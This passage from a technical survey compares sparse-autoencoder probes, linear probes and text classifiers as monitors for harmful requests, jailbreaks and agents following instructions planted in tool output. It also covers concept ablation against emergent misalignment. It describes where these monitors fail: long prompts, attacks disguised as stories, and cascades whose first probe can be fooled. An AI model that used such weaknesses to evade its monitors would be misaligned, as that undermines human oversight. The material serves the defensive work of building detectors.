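Linear erasure finds the directions in the activations that a linear classifier could use to predict gender, and removes them from every activation. It needs gender labels, which can't come from the biased set because the gender and profession labels there are identical, so erasing one would erase the other. But the labels could come from biographies of people in other professions, such as lawyers or dentists. Developers who know the cue can often collect such data even when they can't find any biographies of male nurses. Linear erasure is therefore the natural competitor to SHIFT when the cue is known but isn't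 tied to particular words.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep a model from learning it. Developers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using SAE latents or principal component analysis, and somebody interprets them. During fine-tuning, the developers remove each unwanted direction u from the activation h:

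h′ = h − (h·u)·u

where u has length 1. This is the same subtraction as ablating the fourth latent in the earlier toy example. Later layers can no longer read the concept from this direction, so the model can't lower its training loss by relying on it there and has to fit the data in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues tried this on three tasks. Two were multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue correlated with the correct answer. The third was emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. Their method reduced misaligned answers tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without changing the training data or worsening the model's performance on the training task.

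This is a harder and more relevant test than the biographies, because no short list of words separates writing insecure code from being malicious. But ordinary fine-tuning is a weak baseline. The usual remedy is to change the data, for instance by adding examples of how the model should behave elsewhere, and a tenfold reduction compared with doing nothing doesn't show whether concept ablation works better than that. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with financial advice, removing the bad examples was enough, but half of that data was harmless. Concept ablation is most useful when every example contains insecure code and the developers need the model to learn from that code, because then they can't filter any of it out.

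### Choosing a method

If the cue consists of words or formatting, developers should delete it and retrain. They can check the result by changing "he" to "she" in new biographies and counting how often the answer changes, which requires no labels. They should also try a few layers or models, since the choice of layer made a 7-point difference in the word-deletion tests. If the answers still change after deletion, the classifier is probably picking up gender from something less obvious, such as first names or the mention of a women's college.

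If the cue is harder to delete but easy to label, working on the data is usually the best use of effort. Developers can use a small set of real exceptions both to retrain the classifier and to measure whether the retraining worked. If a large dataset probably contains unmarked exceptions, Li and colleagues' method may find them, provided the cue is strong. If there are none, developers can write some, or label the cue in other text and use linear erasure.

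SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning are for the remaining cases, where developers can recognise the unwanted concept but can't delete it or collect examples without it. These developers also have no balanced dataset for checking whether they removed the right concept or removed too much. A reasonable precaution is to test the method first on a similar problem where balanced data exist and word deletion fails. If the method can't beat linear erasure there, it probably isn't worth the effort of training and inspecting an SAE.

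## Detecting a known problem: sparse-autoencoder features against linear probes and text classifiers

Once developers know exactly what a problem looks like, they can label examples of it and train a detector to run while the model is in use. For instance, a company might want to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. The detector has to check every message, so it needs to use little compute. Some messages will be unlike its training examples, including some from people trying to evade it.

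A linear probe can detect a known problem using activations the model already computes while answering the user. An SAE probe works the same way but takes SAE latents as input instead of raw activations. A text classifier is a separate language model, prompted or fine-tuned to classify the conversation, and needs no activations from the original model.

### Choosing what the probe reads

Developers first have to choose a layer. Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. both used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about halfway through the model. Tillman and Mossing (2025) got their best results on GPT-4o about three quarters of the way through (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*). Developers usually try several layers and keep the one that does best on labelled examples set aside from training.

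They also have to choose which tokens to read. Smith and colleagues found that reading only the marker at the end of the user's message worked nearly as well as reading every token, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole prompt there. But *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo sharply changes the activation at the affected token, which can break a probe that reads only that position. The change fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later avoids most of the problem.

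A probe that reads every token needs a way to combine the results. It can average them or take the highest, or it can learn which tokens matter. An attention probe does the last of these:

score = Σ_t α_t · (v·x_t), where α_t = exp(q·x_t) / Σ_s exp(q·x_s)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and v and q are learned vectors. v·x_t scores how harmful the token looks, and q·x_t determines how much weight that score gets. Suppose a message has two harmless tokens with q·x = 0 and v·x = −1, and one harmful token with q·x = 2 and v·x = 3. The weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the message scores 2.15, whereas the plain average is 0.33. If the message has 999 harmless tokens instead of two, the harmful token's weight falls to 0.007 and the message's score to −0.97, so the probe misses it. Using the highest token score instead would still give 3, but a long harmless document is more likely than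 a short one to contain a high score by chance.

Researchers must also choose how many latents to use in an SAE probe. They usually rank the latents with the class-difference score described earlier, keep the top k, and fit a logistic regression on those. A small k makes the probe easier to inspect. Tillman and Mossing got the best results with about 1,000 latents out of roughly 512,000, although 10 were nearly enough to detect harassment when they had plenty of training data.

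### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported an experiment designed to give SAEs a good chance of outperforming linear probes. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents, for concepts like danger or violence, to avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

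The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse. The label stayed "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The researchers kept some kinds of jailbreak and innocent edit out of training:

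| | Training | OOD test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and a nonsense suffix found by an optimizer | Two other published jailbreak prompts |
| Innocent edits | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |

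The experiment used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. Probes with roughly 5 to 20 latents nearly matched the linear probe on in-distribution prompts but did distinctly worse on the OOD set, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

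A poor match between the SAEs and the chat model explains only part of the SAEs' gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs on the model's own conversations, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the probe's prompts to the SAEs' training data made no significant difference.

They also trained an ordinary linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe can use every latent, so choosing too few latents can't explain any loss. On familiar test prompts, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of the probe on raw activations. On the OOD set, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. There, the probe on x̂ scored a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about 4–5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the probe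 on raw activations. The SAE had discarded information that was useful mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Lost information is probably only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a small k. It could be a vague category that depends on who labels it, but then the linear probe's success on new prompts would be surprising. SAEs may also have latents for accidental patterns as well as for the real signal, so limiting the number of latents wouldn't favour the real signal. The researchers had already used the SAE to find and remove such patterns, including the question marks mentioned earlier. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

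The test was also limited because the competing method's AUC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. It could show that SAE probes were worse or about equal, but not that they were usefully better.

#### The decision to work less on SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then made basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have been enough to prompt this change. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. SAEs also had known technical flaws. In feature absorption, for example, a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers, so it misses some of the cases its label describes.

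The positive results also looked weak. Most of the clear wins over a baseline involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used by programmers). Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a major advance, tasks where they win should be easier to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures, and planned to work more on model diffing, test models of deception, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

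### A test on 113 datasets

An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. They can only make the right pattern easier to learn, which should help most when the training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested SAE probes under increasingly difficult conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

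The "quiver of arrows" test measures whether a developer who already has several good methods would benefit from adding SAE probes, rather than which method has the higher average score. The existing methods were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on raw activations. For each dataset, the procedure picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and reports that method's AUC on test data. It then repeats the selection with SAE probes included.

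Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance when a developer chooses the method with the best validation score. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe gets 0.91 on the validation data by luck and 0.87 on the test data. The developer picks the SAE probe and loses 0.03 in test AUC. With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and balanced classes, this procedure chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

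Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, reducing the training set to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but they produced no meaningful average gain at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half the training labels. Because the validation labels were then wrong too, they compared logistic regression directly with one type of SAE probe, which again had no advantage.

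To test distribution shift, they used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Logistic regression on raw activations usually generalised better than probes on the autoencoder's latents. One cause was that individual latents were too narrow. The living-room latent mentioned earlier had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on prompts translated into French. Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. On two of three datasets, dropping the latents that a language model judged least relevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

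The choice of layer may have favoured the baselines slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there, but some concepts might match a single latent more closely at another layer. The SAE's design seems to matter less. Of eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

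### Max-pooling and attention probes

Bricken and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2024 with their classifiers for dangerous biology prompts. For each latent, they kept its highest activity in the prompt (max-pooling). On synthetic test prompts, the SAE classifier matched or slightly beat one trained on raw activations. The largest gain was on prompts in other languages and encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64, where the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. But the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on prompts written by people.

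The SAEs had a small advantage in this test because Bricken and colleagues had included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data. They also found that the part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct worked about as well for classification as the latents, so it is hard to attribute the result to the SAE isolating the right concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for another explanation of the difference between the two studies. Their main experiments used only the last token, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they added max-pooling to the SAE probes on 60 datasets, this rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could include attention probes and both sides could use either one token or many, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent improvement had come from using more of the text.

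Bricken and colleagues had also tried max-pooling on raw activations, which is a poor baseline. A latent's highest value means that its concept appeared strongly somewhere in the prompt, but the highest value of a single raw activation entry usually has no clear meaning because the entry itself has none. Tillman and Mossing found the same pattern in GPT-4o, where max-pooling helped SAE probes but made linear probes worse.

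Tillman and Mossing's results are somewhat better for SAEs. Their max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token linear probes on most of the tasks they tried. But they did not include attention probes, and the SAE probes transferred worse than linear probes in two of four tests on a different language or conversation format. Training their SAE also took 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. A developer who wants one detector would be better off starting with an attention probe.

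### Does this test what SAEs are for?

Marks argued that the harmful-intent experiment provides little evidence about SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. He thought the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which was worth testing, though he had never seen a strong reason to expect that they would. He would prefer an experiment in which a person decides which latents the classifier may use, as in SHIFT.

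Neel Nanda, a co-author of the experiment, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been satisfied if the SAE had come a close second. The large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because it was a poor SAE or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts. He also stressed that this was only one of several reasons he had changed his view.

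Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different questions. Nanda's is enough for a developer choosing a detector, who has no reason to use an SAE that performs worse than a simpler method. It doesn't show that SAEs are bad at suggesting problems nobody has thought of, where a probe can't be trained because there are no labels.

Marks also argues that a linear probe is a non-interpretability baseline when people use only its score, because they never look at what its direction represents. When such a probe beats an SAE, he concludes that interpretability in general is needed less often, rather than counting the result as a win for interpretability. The same probe can be an interpretability tool if somebody reads its highest-scoring texts, as in the dataset searches above.

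### Probes against language models that read the text

None of the studies above compares its probes with a well-tuned text classifier. Tillman and Mossing come closest, because they also asked GPT-4o directly whether each passage had the property. This was a strong baseline, but every type of probe could beat it with enough labelled data. The probes' advantage was largest at recognising wrong answers to obscure factual questions. However, Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the prompts and didn't let GPT-4o reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods at moderation.

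McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more directly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to flag conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six other datasets. They compared the probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and some fine-tuned on the same synthetic conversations.

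The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models did better. The probes needed about a million times less computation when the 70-billion-parameter model was already running to answer the user, but a developer who had to run it just for the probe would lose this advantage.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to use alone on rare problems. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes cases in a million conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

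A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run help a lot. Even 32 improved the probes, and with more, the probes beat the best prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so this doesn't show that probes benefit more than those models would. The probes could also make crude mistakes. One flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

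#### How large a text classifier can a probe replace?

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) compared probes with fine-tuned text classifiers of several sizes at detecting requests for information about bioweapons. All the models belonged to the Claude 3 Sonnet family. A linear probe that averaged activations over all tokens did worse than the smallest text classifier. A linear probe that used the maximum of a running average of token scores did about as well as, or slightly better than, a classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected.

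Retraining the last layer of the protected model as a classifier worked even better. It roughly matched a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, while adding only one layer's worth of computation. This method also uses the model's internals, but nobody has to interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the prompts they used came from attackers who were trying to fool other systems. People attacking the probes directly might find weaknesses the test missed.

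#### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues found that long prompts were the hardest part of building a usable probe. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests hidden among code in prompts that could run to about a million tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise short attacks as parts of stories. Their overall error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

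| Detector | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 6.06 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 13.42 | 33.87 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38 | 1.34 | 35.50 |
| Selected probe (attention within short windows) | 2.64 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 55.41 | 41.76 |
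| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18 | 99.13 | 47.56 |

The averaged linear probe missed nearly every long attack, and the ordinary attention probe missed most of them, as the worked example above suggests. The selected probe avoids this by applying attention within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest window score. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The running-average method from Cunningham and colleagues caught over 98% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts, so its overall error was higher than the averaged linear probe's.

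The selected probe did better than Gemini Flash Lite and slightly worse than Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of running a language model. Kramár and colleagues chose this design after comparing test results, so its score may be slightly too high. The probes were also trained on labelled data, while the Gemini models had only a prompt. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the Gemini models' results, but a fine-tuned text classifier might have done better.

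#### Using both

A developer doesn't have to choose between a probe and a text classifier. A cascade runs the probe on every message and sends only some of them to a language model. Its average cost per message is

total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of language model

where f is the share of messages sent on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the language model and sends on 8% of messages, the cascade costs 8.1% as much as using the language model for everything.

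Kramár and colleagues' best cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging a probe's score with a language model's could help even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The probe did not improve the accuracy of the best language model in their study, but their cascade came close to that model's performance with much less computation.

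*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade for protecting Claude. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends those it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a text classifier. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the previous system raised compute costs by 23.7%, and the new one raises them by about 1%. A cascade does add a weak point, because an attacker who fools the first probe never reaches the stronger classifier.

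### From a good score to a useful alarm

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 92 score lower. The AUC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows only five false alarms has to be above all the harmful cases, so the detector catches none of them.

Gao (2026) reports a real case much like this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. An AI agent read a tool's output containing planted malicious instructions, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms were also unreliable, with actual rates of 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for a detector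 combining activations with text.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Developers therefore need to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate over a whole task rather than a single message.

They also need enough harmless examples to set it. Suppose they put the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores happened to fall below the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this below 5%, they need

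m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Setting a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 59 harmless tasks, and a rate of 1% requires at least 299. One of Gao's four tests had only 23, so he set no threshold and reported no detection rate for that test.

For the other three, this table shows the percentage of cases caught with thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms:

| What the detector predicts | Text only | Activations only | Both |
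| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 37.8 | 50.0 | 64.2 |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Whether an agent will follow planted instructions | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Activations clearly helped on the first two tasks but not on the third. The gain on high-stakes conversations is less impressive than the gain on refusals, because the text detector for those conversations used only simple word patterns. The text detector for refusals also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which made it a stronger baseline. The combined detector still missed more than a quarter of the refusals.

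Small numerical differences between computers are a lesser concern. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the batch size or numerical precision flipped fewer than 1 in 1,000 verdicts on prompts. While a model is writing an answer, the same differences can change which words it chooses, and nearly all changes in the verdict occur when this happens. The paper recommends comparing verdicts example by example, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

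Gao also points out that activations can't contain more information about a case than the full text the model has read. The model computes its activations from that text, so an ideal detector could read the text and compute the same activations. But that detector would need a copy of the model, and real text classifiers don't simulate the model they monitor. A probe reads activations the model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computation.

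This advantage should be greatest when the label depends on the particular model. A good reader can recognise a request for a cyberattack from its text, and the best prompted language models did so at least as well as probes. It is harder to tell from the text whether a particular model will refuse a request, or whether it has internal evidence against an answer it just gave. Gao's results on refusals and Tillman and Mossing's results on factual errors are early evidence that probes can help with these tasks, though neither study compared probes with a text classifier fine-tuned for the task.
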